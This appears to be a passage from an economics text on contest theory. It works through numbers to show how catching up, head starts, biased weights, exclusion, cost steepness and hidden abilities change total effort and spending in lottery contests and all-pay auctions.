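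These results also depend on the lottery rule, under which the chances of winning depend on the ratio of the scores. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the chances depend on the difference between the scores, so equal head starts cancel out and head starts are relative types. Drugov and Ryvkin show that total effort in the tournament is highest when head starts are equal, as long as small differences in luck are more likely than large ones. Total effort therefore rises when a laggard catches up to the leader's head start.

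The same can happen in a Tullock contest if the rule is exponential. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that two contestants then make equal efforts even when their head starts differ. Suppose a contestant whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2d)), and effort costs half its square. If the leader has a head start of 0.2, total effort is 0.96. It rises to 1 when the laggard gets the same head start.

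In an all-pay auction, giving the weaker contestant a head start can also benefit whoever receives the effort, because the stronger contestant has to overcome the head start to win. *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2008) found this benefit in an all-pay auction with incomplete information.

The lottery rule is a reasonable approximation of a real contest if a fixed lead matters less as both sides make more progress, as when a ten-page lead matters a lot in 20-page reports but very little in 500-page ones. The difference rule is better if a fixed lead matters equally at any level of progress, as when a ten-second lead counts the same in a short race and a long one.

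### Which measure answers which question

Four measures are in common use, and each suits a different question.

*Effective effort* is a suitable measure for a research funder that benefits from everyone's results. *Spending* matters most when the effort has no value in itself, as in a fight over monopoly rights.

*Rent dissipation*, or total spending as a fraction of the prize's value, is useful for comparing contests with different prizes. If the prize doubles in value for two equal rivals, their total spending doubles from 0.5 to 1, but dissipation stays at 50 percent. When the contestants value the prize differently, the analyst has to choose whose value to divide by. With values of 1 and 0.5, total spending of 0.333 is a third of the leader's value, two thirds of the laggard's, and 40 percent of the prize's expected value to whoever wins.

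The *winner's effort* suits the organizer of a public tender, who will use only the winning entry. When the laggard's unit cost is 2, the leader wins two times in three with an effective effort of 0.222, and the laggard wins one time in three with 0.111. The winner's expected effort is therefore 0.667 × 0.222 + 0.333 × 0.111 = 0.185. This is lower than the highest effort, 0.222, because the leader sometimes loses.

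The table applies all four measures to the two thefts by a laggard with a unit cost of 2.

| Measure | Question | Laggard's unit cost falls to 1 | Laggard gains a head start of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective effort | How much new progress do the contestants make? | 0.333 → 0.500 | 0.333 → 0.283 |
| Spending | How many resources do they use up? | 0.444 → 0.500 | 0.444 → 0.344 |
| Rent dissipation | What share of the prize's value do they use up? | 44% → 50% | 44% → 34% |
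| Winner's effort | How much new work goes into the winning entry? | 0.185 → 0.250 | 0.185 → 0.169 |

Head starts complicate the last measure. The stolen component is part of the laggard's finished product, so the winner's expected score stays at 0.185 even though the winner does less new work. The score is the relevant measure for a customer who cares about product quality.

The measures agree on the direction of each change in this table, but they don't always. If a laggard with a unit cost of 5 gets a head start of 0.25, it stops working and the leader works harder. Total effective effort rises from 0.167 to 0.25, while spending falls from 0.278 to 0.25.

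Some questions need a different measure. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a recruiter wants the best candidate to win, however hard the candidates try. Leveling can work against that aim. When the laggard's unit cost falls from 4 to 2, total effort rises, but the more able contestant's chance of winning drops from 80 to 67 percent.

A designer may also care about both total effort and the highest individual effort, as in Seel and Wasser's (2014) *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*. Chowdhury and colleagues report that a moderate amount of inequality suits such a designer.

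### A checklist for classifying a real change

Suppose a drug company that trails its rival suddenly catches up. The following steps show what to calculate.

1. **Identify what changed for the laggard.** If it hired chemists who make every later experiment more productive, its unit cost fell. If it obtained finished trial data, it gained a head start. If the market for the drug grew for this company alone, its prize value rose. Where several of these happened together, estimate each separately.
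2. **Check whether the leader changed too.** If the chemists came from the leader, the leader's unit cost may have risen, and the change is more than a catch-up.
3. **Choose the measure.** A patient group that wants a better drug needs the winner's score, while an investor worried about waste needs spending.
4. **Test for absolute types.** Imagine two equal companies that both improve by the same amount. If the chosen measure would change, calculate it before the catch-up, then with the gap closed at the same average ability, and finally after the catch-up. The first step is leveling.
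5. **If there is a head start, check the rule and who is still working.** Decide whether the ratio or the difference between the scores determines the chances of winning. Then check that no company's head start is already larger than the score it would aim for, because such a company would make no further effort.

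## Repeating the calculation with three or more contestants

With three contestants, narrowing one gap can widen another. If the second-best company catches up with the leader, the weakest company falls further behind its nearest rival. It may then stop trying, which never happens in a lottery contest between two.

### The general solution

Suppose several contestants compete under the lottery rule. Contestant i has unit cost cᵢ and makes effective effort xᵢ, and everyone's effective effort adds up to X. The first-order condition has the same form as with two contestants:

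(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ

Multiplying both sides by X turns the left side into 1 − xᵢ/X, which is one minus the contestant's chance of winning, pᵢ. So

pᵢ = 1 − cᵢX

The chances of the n active contestants add up to 1. If their unit costs add up to C, then n − CX = 1, which gives

X = (n − 1)/C

For two contestants with unit costs 1 and c, this is the familiar 1/(1 + c).

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, call the equation for pᵢ a *share function*. For each possible total, it gives the share that a contestant would want to contribute. In equilibrium, these shares add up to 1.

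Suppose three contestants have unit costs of 1, 2 and 2.5. If total effort X were 0.3, they would want shares of 70, 40 and 25 percent, which add up to 135 percent. If X were 0.45, they would want 55, 10 and 0 percent, which add up to only 65 percent. The shares add up to 100 percent when X = 2/5.5, or about 0.364. No other total works, because every positive share shrinks as X grows.

| | Unit cost | Chance of winning | Effective effort | Spending |
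|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 64% | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Middle contestant | 2 | 27% | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| Weakest contestant | 2.5 | 9% | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.364 | 0.512 |

The leader now spends nearly three times as much as the weakest contestant, whereas two contestants would always spend the same amount.

If the contestants value the prize differently, the formulas for X and the chances of winning still hold once each contestant's unit cost is divided by the value they place on the prize.

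### Who stays out

A contestant whose unit cost is 1/X or more stays out, because the first unit of effort adds only 1/X to the chance of winning. In the example the cutoff is 2.75, and the weakest contestant's unit cost is only just below it.

The cutoff depends on X, and X depends on who is active, so the reasoning looks circular. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2010), in *Leveling the Lobbying Process*, give a simple test, which they credit to Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*. Rank the contestants from the lowest unit cost to the highest. Contestant number k is active if

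(k − 1)cₖ < c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

This condition always holds for k = 2, so at least two contestants are active. For k = 3, the contestant's unit cost must be less than the sum of the two lower ones. For k = 4, it must be less than half the sum of the three lower ones. In an example from Franke and colleagues, rescaled here to give the leader a unit cost of 1, the next two contestants have unit costs of 1.5 and 1.75. A fourth contestant is active if its unit cost is 2 but not if it is 2.25.

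*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent test in a model of platforms such as Topcoder, where workers choose which contests to enter. In the simplest version of the model, the test determines which of a contest's entrants do any work.

The cutoff is stricter when there are several leaders. If two contestants both have a unit cost of 1, anyone with a unit cost of 2 or more stays out. Cornes and Hartley's results imply that five such leaders keep out anyone at 1.25 or above, and eleven keep out anyone at 1.1 or above. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) therefore concludes that differences in ability stop reducing total spending in very large contests, because the only contestants still active are the ablest, who are all alike.

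All of this assumes that the first unit of effort has a limited effect on the chance of winning. In a Tullock contest that raises effort to a power below 1, the first tiny amount of effort raises that chance so much that everyone takes part, however weak. Cornes and Hartley consider this unrealistic and show that a small change to the formula restores the cutoff.

### Why balance raises spending

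Each contestant spends cᵢxᵢ. Its effective effort is pᵢX, and cᵢX equals 1 − pᵢ, so its spending is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding this up over all contestants gives

total spending = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Since the prize is worth 1, this is also rent dissipation. The sum of squares is the chance that the same contestant would win both times if the contest were held twice, independently. Dissipation is therefore the chance of getting two different winners, so contestants use up more of the prize when the winner is harder to predict.

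In the example, the squares of 0.636, 0.273 and 0.091 add up to 0.488, so the contestants spend the remaining 0.512 of the prize. Three equal contestants would spend 0.667. Cornes and Hartley show that the shortfall from equal contestants' spending is exactly the sum of the squared differences between each contestant's chance and 1/n. So n active contestants never spend more than (n − 1)/n of the prize, and they spend that much only if they are identical.

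Now suppose all three unit costs move to their average of 1.833. As with two contestants, total effective effort doesn't change, but spending rises from 0.512 to 0.667. Before the change, the leader supplied 64 percent of the effective effort at a unit cost of 1. Afterwards every unit costs 1.833, so the same total requires more spending.

Partial leveling works in the same direction. Let V be the variance of the active contestants' unit costs divided by the square of their average. Some algebra gives

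total spending = (n − 1)/n × [1 − (n − 1)V]

As long as the same contestants remain active, any change that reduces the relative spread of unit costs raises total spending. In the example, V is 0.116, and the formula gives 0.512 again.

Stein had found a similar result for contestants who value the prize differently. Ryvkin reports that variation in valuations lowers rent dissipation in Stein's model if the number of active contestants stays the same, and that Cornes and Hartley later extended the result.

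Suppose a unit of effort costs everyone 1, and the prize is worth 1 to two contestants and 0.1 to a third. The third stays out, and the other two spend 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. If all three valued the prize at the average of 0.7, they would all take part but spend only 0.467 in total. Leveling reduces total spending here because it lowers the prize's value to the two contestants who were doing all the spending.

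### When catching the leader lowers spending

A catch-up can reduce spending even when the prize is worth the same to everyone. In the earlier example, the unit costs are 1, 2 and 2.5. As the middle contestant's cost falls towards the leader's, the weakest contestant stays active only while its unit cost is below the sum of the other two, so it drops out when the middle contestant's cost reaches 1.5.

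| Middle contestant's unit cost | Chances of winning (leader, middle, weakest) | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64%, 27%, 9% | 0.364 | 0.512 |
| 1.75 | 62%, 33%, 5% | 0.381 | 0.503 |
| 1.5 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| 1.25 | 56%, 44%, 0% | 0.444 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Effective effort rises throughout, because in this model a fall in an active contestant's unit cost always raises it, whether or not another contestant drops out. Spending falls to 0.480 and then rises to 0.500. It can't return to 0.512 because two active contestants never spend more than half the prize.

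Spending falls at first because the middle contestant takes most of its extra chance of winning from the weakest one. Each rival's chance is 1 − cᵢX, so when X rises, a rival with a higher unit cost loses more. As the middle contestant's unit cost falls from 2 to 1.75, its chance of winning rises by 6.1 percentage points. Of that gain, 4.3 points come from the weakest contestant and 1.7 from the leader. The leader remains a clear favorite while the weakest contestant has little chance of winning, which makes the winner easier to predict.

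To find out when this happens, write each contestant's spending as cᵢX(1 − cᵢX). Let Q be the sum of the squared unit costs. Total spending is then CX − QX², and substituting (n − 1)/C for X gives

total spending = (n − 1) − (n − 1)²Q/C²

The derivative of this with respect to one contestant's unit cost, cₖ, is

−2(n − 1)²(cₖ − Q/C)/C²

A small fall in one contestant's unit cost, cₖ, raises total spending only if cₖ is above Q/C. In the example, Q is 11.25 and C is 5.5, so the threshold is about 2.05. The middle contestant's unit cost of 2 is just below it, and the weakest contestant's is above it.

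Q/C averages the unit costs with more weight on the higher ones, so it is never below the ordinary average. When unit costs differ, an improvement by anyone at or below the ordinary average reduces spending. With only two contestants, the laggard's unit cost is always above the threshold, so this exception never appeared in the earlier calculations.

An analyst who can estimate the chances of winning but not the costs can use an equivalent test. A small improvement to a contestant raises total spending only if that contestant's chance of winning is below total spending divided by n − 1. Here that threshold is 0.512/2, or about 26 percent, so the weakest contestant, with a 9 percent chance, meets the condition and the middle contestant, with a 27 percent chance, does not.

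Both tests apply only to small changes. Suppose the weakest contestant's unit cost falls from 2.5 to 1. Spending rises to a peak of 0.571 when that cost reaches 1.67, then falls to 0.500, which is below its starting level. It falls because the former middle contestant, whose unit cost is still 2, is now the weakest and eventually drops out.

The exception doesn't need unusual numbers. Suppose a leader with unit cost 1 faces two identical laggards, and one of them fully catches up.

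| Unit cost of both laggards at the start | Total spending before | Total spending after one catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.500 |

Leveling reduces spending whenever the weaker contestants start between 1 and 2.5, and raises it only when they start further behind. So when three contestants are already fairly close in ability, leveling often lowers spending, contrary to the usual claim, though the drop is sometimes small.

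### What an effort-maximizing designer would do

Many papers on leveling are instead about how a designer should bias the rules to get the most effort. Franke and colleagues imagine a politician who awards a monopoly right and wants as much lobbying as possible. The politician can't change the lobbyists' abilities, but can give more weight to some lobbyists' efforts than to others'. Each lobbyist's chance of winning is then their share of the total weighted effort.

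Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, found a way to simplify this problem. Instead of searching for the best weights, they let the designer choose the chances of winning directly, and they prove that some set of weights will produce any chances the designer wants. In a lottery contest each contestant still spends pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), whatever the weights, so its real effort is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/cᵢ. Giving it a slightly better chance changes that effort at the rate

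(1 − 2pᵢ)/cᵢ

This rate is negative when a contestant's chance of winning is above one half. A contestant with a 70 percent chance makes no more effort than it would with a 30 percent chance, so the designer could give the extra 40 percentage points to its rivals and get more effort from them. Fu and Wu conclude that no contestant should have more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

The rate is zero at exactly one half, so bringing in another contestant barely reduces the effort of the other two. Suppose the contestants with unit costs 1 and 2 each win with probability one half. Moving one percentage point of probability to a third contestant with a unit cost of 2.5 adds about 0.004 of effort from that contestant and reduces the combined effort of the other two by less than 0.0001. The best rule therefore keeps at least three contestants active whenever three are available, as Franke and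 colleagues had already shown for the lottery contest.

Equal odds generally maximize total effort only when there are two contestants. When four unequal contestants each have a 25 percent chance of winning, contestant i's effort rises with their chance at a rate of 0.5/cᵢ. This rate is higher for stronger contestants, so shifting some chance from a weak contestant to a strong one raises total effort. The designer should therefore help weaker contestants, but not so much that the odds become equal.

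Franke and colleagues give an example with unit costs of 1, 2, 2 and 4. The table adds spending and the case of equal odds, both calculated from the formulas above.

| | Equal weights | Effort-maximizing weights | Weights that equalize the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 60%, 20%, 20%, 0% | 39%, 28%, 28%, 6% | 25% each |
| Total effective effort | 0.400 | 0.451 | 0.422 |
| Total spending | 0.560 | 0.691 | 0.750 |

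The best weights draw in the weakest lobbyist, who stays out under equal weights, but this lobbyist's effort is only 0.013. Nearly all of the gain in total effort comes from handicapping the leader relative to the other two. In a variant where the weakest lobbyist's unit cost is 6, that lobbyist stays out even under the best weights, and total effort still reaches 0.450.

Spending is highest when the odds are equal, because the prize is worth the same to everyone and spending equals one minus the sum of the squared chances of winning. Franke and colleagues suggest that limiting a politician's power to favor particular lobbyists would reduce wasted effort. In their example, returning to equal weights cuts effort by 11 percent and spending by 19 percent, so the case for such limits looks stronger when measured by spending.

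Outside the lottery contest, the best rule may favor the strong instead of the weak. Fu and Wu consider ten contestants whose values for the prize range from 2.0 to 2.9. Under the lottery rule, the best weights favor the weakest contestant, whose weight is about 1.2 times that of the strongest. If the contest instead raises effort to the power 0.4, the strongest should get about 3.6 times the weight of the weakest. The designer wants the same chances of winning in both cases. But with the lower power, strong contestants gain less of an advantage from their extra effort, so they need more weight to win as often as the designer wants.

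Weak contestants also lose their place if the designer cares only about the winner's effort. Fu and Wu prove that the best rule then keeps just the two strongest active and lets the stronger one win more often. With unit costs of 1, 2 and 2.5, equal weights give an expected winner's effort of 0.177. Keeping out the weakest contestant and giving the leader a 58 percent chance raises it to 0.192. (Excluding the strongest contestant can pay in an all-pay auction, but Fu and Wu find that any exclusion in their contests should start with the weakest.)

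### Why biased rules differ from changes in ability

These results do not by themselves support the view that catch-up raises effort, because extra weight, like the sales manager's discount in the two-contestant case, changes incentives and not productivity. If the unit costs are 1, 2 and 2.5 and a designer doubles the weight on the middle contestant's effort, the weakest contestant drops out and the other two spend 0.25 each, just as after a full catch-up. But the middle contestant's 0.25 produces only 0.125 units of effective effort.

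| | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.364 | 0.512 |
| Double weight for the middle contestant | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Effort-maximizing weights | 0.430 | 0.657 |
| Middle contestant's unit cost falls to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

No set of weights can raise effective effort above 0.430, but a real catch-up can.

The designer also sets all the weights together, so it can protect the weakest contestant while helping the middle one. In the example, the best weights give the three contestants 41, 32 and 27 percent chances of winning. When one contestant catches up on its own, nobody adjusts the weights for the others, and the weakest may drop out. The finding that good rules draw in weak contestants therefore doesn't show that a catch-up will draw them in too.

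## Testing the assumptions about luck, costs and information

Most of the calculations so far assume that the lottery rule fixes how much luck counts, that each unit of effort costs as much as the last, and that the contestants know each other's ability. With two contestants, changing the first assumption mainly changes the size of leveling's effect on total effort. Changing either of the others can reverse that effect.

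### How much luck decides the outcome

The general Tullock contest raises each effort to a power r:

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

This power, r, is the contest's *sensitivity* to effort. A contestant whose effective effort is twice its rival's wins 59 percent of the time when r is 0.5, 67 percent when r is 1 and 80 percent when r is 2.

The solution follows the same steps as before. Multiplying each first-order condition by that contestant's own effort shows that both sides spend r × p₁ × p₂. Because they spend the same amount, the leader produces c times as much effective effort as the laggard, and the odds in its favor are cʳ to 1. Writing k for cʳ gives

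total spending = 2rk/(1 + k)²

The formula holds only while the laggard is willing to take part. Its expected net gain is p₂ − rp₁p₂, or p₂(1 − rp₁), which turns negative once rp₁ exceeds 1. Since p₁ is k/(1 + k), the condition is

r ≤ 1 + 1/k

The limit on r is 2 for equal contestants and about 1.38 for c = 2. Up to that limit, the contest has a *pure-strategy equilibrium*, in which each contestant picks a single level of effort. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, collects the results for r above the limit. Between the limit and r = 2, the laggard stays out with some probability. Above 2, both contestants randomize, and the average results match those of an all-pay auction.

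That last case can be solved in five steps.

1. The laggard never makes more than 1/c of effective effort, because that would cost more than the prize. The leader can win for certain by going just above 1/c, which leaves it a net gain of 1 − 1/c.
2. Neither side can settle on one level of effort. If it did, its rival would either go just above that level or give up, and then the first choice would no longer be the best one. Both therefore randomize between 0 and 1/c.
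3. The laggard is willing to randomize only if every level of effort x gives it a chance of winning equal to its cost, cx. The leader's effort must therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1/c. Its average is 1/(2c), which is also the leader's spending.
4. The leader is willing to randomize only if its chance of winning minus its effort is always 1 − 1/c. For this to hold, the laggard has to stay out with probability 1 − 1/c and otherwise spread its effort evenly over the same range. Its average effective effort is 1/(2c²), and its spending is 1/(2c).
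5. Total spending is therefore 1/c.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give the same equilibrium for bidders who value the prize differently.

The table shows the effect of full leveling on a laggard with a unit cost of 2. The row for r = 1.5 lies in the range where only the laggard randomizes. Total spending in that range is 2(r − 1)^(1 − 1/r)/(rc), which follows from the leader's first-order condition and the laggard's expected payoff of zero.

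| Sensitivity (r) | Leader's chance of winning at c = 2 | Spending at c = 2 | Spending at c = 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.243 | 0.250 | 3% |
| 1 (lottery contest) | 67% | 0.444 | 0.500 | 12.5% |
| 1.38 | 72% | 0.553 | 0.690 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.529 | 0.750 | 42% |
| All-pay auction | 75% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 100% |

So narrowing the gap has the largest effect on total spending when luck plays the smallest role. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, cutting the laggard's unit cost by 1 percent raises total spending by about r(p₁ − p₂) percent. In a lottery contest where the leader wins 80 percent of the time, the increase is 0.6 percent, and it approaches zero as the rivals become equal. In the all-pay auction it is 1 percent however close the rivals are. The earlier finding that closing the last of a gap hardly changes spending therefore depends on luck. When the laggard's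 unit cost falls from 1.1 to 1, spending rises from 0.499 to 0.500 in the lottery contest, but from 0.909 to 1 in the all-pay auction.

It doesn't follow that less luck always means more spending. If c is 4, total spending is 0.32 in the lottery contest and only 0.25 in the all-pay auction. Setting 2c/(1 + c)² equal to 1/c puts the crossover at a unit cost of about 2.41. Sahm finds that total effort first rises and then falls as sensitivity increases, and that it peaks at a lower sensitivity when the contestants are less equal. (Sahm's totals correspond to effective effort here, but at any given c the two measures move together, because both sides spend the same.)

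*The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for contests with many contestants. A more accurate ranking motivates contestants who are unsure whether they will win. But it discourages the weak, and it makes the strong complacent because a tiny lead is now enough to win.

An analyst can estimate r from past contests by comparing effective efforts with results:

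r = ln(odds of winning) / ln(ratio of effective efforts)

If teams that complete twice as many successful trials as their rivals win 80 percent of the time, r is ln 4/ln 2, or 2. If they win 59 percent of the time, r is about 0.5. Budgets can't replace trials in this calculation, because in this model both sides spend the same amount however unequal the sides are. The all-pay auction predicts that the weaker side will sit out some contests and compete hard in others that look much the same, so that pattern is another clue.

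### When removing the strongest contestant raises effort

In an all-pay auction, the gap between the two best contestants can matter so much that the others compete harder when the best one leaves. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found this in *Rigging the lobbying process*, a study of politicians who collect contributions from lobbyists. A politician who wants to raise as much money as possible may do better to exclude the lobbyists who value the favor most. Economists call this the *exclusion principle*.

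Suppose three contestants have unit costs of 1, 2 and 2.2. In the all-pay auction, only the two strongest are active, and the weaker of those two stays out half the time. Without the leader, the other two are nearly equal and compete fiercely. For two active contestants with unit costs k < c, the five steps give total spending of k/c and total effective effort of (k + c)/(2c²).

| | All three may enter | Leader excluded |
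|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction: effective effort | 0.375 | 0.434 |
| All-pay auction: spending | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Lottery contest: effective effort | 0.385 | 0.238 |
| Lottery contest: spending | 0.544 | 0.499 |

The lobbyists in the original paper differ in how much they value the favor, so the politician's revenue corresponds to effective effort here. Excluding the leader raises effective effort only if the third contestant is close to the second. If the first two contestants have unit costs of 1 and 2, the third's unit cost must be below about 2.43. At 2.5, excluding the leader still raises spending, to 0.8, but lowers effective effort from 0.375 to 0.36.

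Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the principle does not apply to the lottery contest. This follows from the share functions introduced earlier. The shares add up to 1 in equilibrium, so if one contestant leaves, the remaining shares add up to less than 1 at the old total effective effort, X. Each share grows only when X falls, so X has to fall, whoever leaves.

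The argument doesn't carry over to spending, however. In a lottery contest with unit costs of 1, 10 and 10, the leader wins 90 percent of the time and total spending is 0.177. Excluding the leader raises total spending to 0.5 and lowers effective effort from 0.095 to 0.05. Excluding a dominant contestant from a lottery contest can therefore waste more resources and produce less.

Fang reports a similar contrast for spending caps. Che and Gale found in 1998 that a cap on lobbying can increase total lobbying in an all-pay auction with two bidders. Suppose the bidders have unit costs of 1 and 2, and a rule limits each to 0.24 units of effective effort. Both then exert the maximum, because the leader can no longer outbid the laggard and each has an even chance of winning. Total effective effort rises from 0.375 to 0.48. In a lottery contest with the same costs, a cap of 0.2 lowers the leader's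 effort from 0.222 to 0.2 but raises the laggard's only from 0.111 to 0.116, so the total falls. Fang proves that such a cap never raises total effort in a lottery contest.

Even without luck, a designer can often do better by changing the rule for winning than by excluding anyone. Gale and Stegeman propose requiring the strongest bidder to beat the others by a set margin. With unit costs of 1 and 2, the leader adds the whole margin to its usual effort, as long as the margin is below 0.5. A margin just under 0.5 therefore raises total effective effort from 0.375 under the ordinary rule to nearly 0.875. The laggard behaves as before and wins just as often. With the best margin, the designer never gains by excluding the strongest bidder.

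The most useful evidence on exclusion would come from contests where the favorite dropped out for unrelated reasons, such as an illness or a parent company's bankruptcy. If the next two contestants were close in ability and their extra effort more than replaced the favorite's, the all-pay auction is the better description. Under the lottery rule, the remaining contestants often work harder too, but they never fully replace the lost effective effort.

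### How quickly the cost of effort rises

A constant unit cost is plausible for leaflets, which a campaign can often buy at the same price in any quantity. It is much less plausible for the candidate's speeches, since each extra one takes time from sleep or travel. Ryvkin studies the effect of inequality when each unit of effort costs more than the last.

Contests with rising costs and unequal contestants are hard to solve exactly, so Ryvkin uses an approximation. It starts from equal contestants and expands total effort in powers of small differences in ability. If one contestant gains as much ability as another loses, the first-order effects cancel, because equal contestants respond in the same way to a small change. The squared differences remain, and they add up to the variance of abilities multiplied by a number that can be positive or negative. Earlier studies stopped at the first-order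 terms, so they couldn't detect any effect of inequality on total effort. The method covers only fairly small gaps in ability.

Ryvkin finds that if average ability stays the same, greater inequality in ability raises total effort when effort costs are not too steep and lowers it when they are steep enough.

The tournament used earlier to show that inequality can raise effort gives a simple threshold. Keep its multipliers and its range of luck, but let an effort of e cost eᵐ/m instead of e²/2, so that a higher m means steeper costs. One more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by half its multiplier α and costs e^(m − 1). Setting the two equal gives

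e = (α/2)^(1/(m − 1))

Now compare two contestants with multipliers of 1 with a pair at 1.2 and 0.8.

| m | Total effort, equal | Total effort, unequal | Change for the stronger | Change for the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.520 | +0.110 | −0.090 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 1.414 | 1.407 | +0.067 | −0.075 |

The threshold in this tournament is m = 2. Below it, costs rise gently enough that the stronger contestant can work a lot more, and an ability gap raises total effort. Above it, costs rise steeply, so the stronger contestant is already close to its limit and adds little while the weaker one still cuts back, and the gap lowers total effort. With multipliers of 1 + d and 1 − d, total effort is 0.5 + 0.5d² when m is 1.5, and roughly 1.414 − 0.177d² when m is 3. The d² terms are the squared terms in Ryvkin's approximation, and they are small for modest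 gaps.

The result also depends on what the analyst adds up. The table totals effort before the multiplier, such as hours worked. If the analyst instead totals progress, meaning hours times the multiplier, inequality raises the total even at m = 3, from 1.414 to 1.435, because more of the hours come from the more productive contestant. A union worried about overwork and a research funder could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same contest.

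In a two-player Tullock contest, steeper costs have the same effect on spending as more luck. If effective effort x costs cxᵐ, treating xᵐ as the effort makes the unit cost constant and changes the sensitivity from r to r/m. A lottery contest (r = 1) in which costs rise with the square of effort therefore behaves like a linear-cost contest with r = 0.5, and lowering the laggard's c from 2 to 1 raises spending by only 3 percent.

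Steep effort costs also limit what a designer can gain by removing luck. Morgan and colleagues show that even among many equally able contestants, some stop trying once the ranking becomes accurate enough. The others work harder, but if each extra unit of output is harder to produce than the last, their additional output doesn't make up for the output lost. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms commit to not ranking employees on the detailed performance data available to them. If a firm's rigorous hiring has produced a staff of similar ability, a very accurate ranking could reduce their output.

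To tell which side of the threshold a real contest falls on, an analyst can estimate how much the cost of the last hour rises when a contestant doubles its effort. In the tournament above, the threshold is a doubling of that cost. A laboratory that can hire more technicians at the going wage is well below it, while one that depends on a few specialists who already work weekends may be above it. Overtime rates, hiring delays and the results of past budget increases can all inform this estimate.

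### Skills that nobody knows for certain

A firm that hires two graduates may know that one has the better record without knowing which will be better at the job. The graduates don't know either. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022) analyze this kind of contest in *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*. Everyone knows how likely each contestant is to have any given level of skill, but nobody knows the actual levels. The contestant with the higher output wins.

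If both face the same costs and combine skill with effort in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they make the same effort, even if one is very likely to be better. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two outputs would otherwise tie. If both make the same effort, a tie means that they have the same skill, and the likelihood of that is the same seen from either side. Both therefore have the same reason to add effort. When output is simply skill plus effort and the prize is 1, each contestant works until

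marginal cost of effort = ∫ f₁(x) f₂(x) dx

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the two skills, and Bastani and colleagues call their product the "collision density". A wider gap in expected skill lowers effort if it makes ties less likely and raises effort if it makes ties more likely.

Ties often become less likely as the ability gap widens. Suppose both skills are spread evenly over a range of length 1, and an effort of e costs e². If the ranges coincide, the integral is 1 and each contestant makes an effort of 0.5. If one range is 0.2 higher, the integral falls to 0.8 and each effort falls to 0.4. This is the discouragement effect, which here reduces both contestants' efforts equally.

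Bastani and colleagues give an example in which effort rises when a gap in average skill opens. The first contestant's skill follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.75, so low values are more common than high ones. The second contestant's skill is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which gives the same mean. Moving the second range down by 0.0625 makes that contestant weaker on average, but it also shifts its skill to levels that are more common for its rival. Ties become more likely, and each contestant's effort rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Higher ability can't explain the increase, since average ability has fallen.

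More uncertainty about a contestant's skill can also raise effort. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, both contestants have an expected skill of 1, and the first contestant's skill again follows an exponential distribution. When the range of the second contestant's skill widens from 0.5–1.5 to 0–2, each contestant's effort rises from 0.38 to 0.43. Bastani and colleagues suggest that an employer might get more effort by pairing an experienced worker with a newcomer whose skill is hard to judge.

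These examples show that the usual result can fail, but not how often. Three or more unequal contestants also generally don't exert equal effort in equilibrium, because each has to beat the best of a different set of opponents.

The theory suggests looking at how often contests end in a near tie. If near ties become more common as expected skills converge, leveling should raise effort. If the weaker contestants' results already cluster where the stronger ones' most often fall, an improvement in the weaker contestants' skills could make near ties rarer and reduce effort.

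### Rivals that cannot see each other's ability

Contestants may also know their own ability but not their rivals'. Ryvkin's result about steep and gentle costs still holds, with the variance now describing the spread of abilities that contestants might have. The exclusion principle is less robust. Gale and Stegeman point out that if bidders know only their own valuations, drawn independently from the same distribution, an organizer who wants the most revenue should admit as many bidders as possible.

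An all-pay auction between two contestants shows the effect of hiding abilities. Each contestant's ability t, measured as progress per dollar, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If abilities are hidden, the equilibrium effective effort is t²/2. A contestant of ability t who makes the effort meant for ability s wins with probability s and spends s²/(2t), and the net gain is highest when s equals t. Average effective effort is 1/6 each, or 0.333 in total.

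If the same two contestants can see each other's ability, the earlier formulas apply to each pair of abilities. Averaging over all pairs gives total effective effort of 5/18, or 0.278. Average spending is 0.5 whether or not abilities are visible. Secrecy raises effective effort here because a strong contestant can't tell when its rival is weak and so doesn't reduce its effort, which means more of the spending comes from the abler contestant.

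Secrecy also changes how much spending rises after a single catch-up. When the laggard's unit cost fell from 4 to 2 in the lottery contest, half of the increase in spending came from the leader. If the leader doesn't know that anything has changed, it keeps spending 0.16 and only the laggard responds. Total spending then rises from 0.32 to 0.406, and reaches 0.444 only after the leader finds out.

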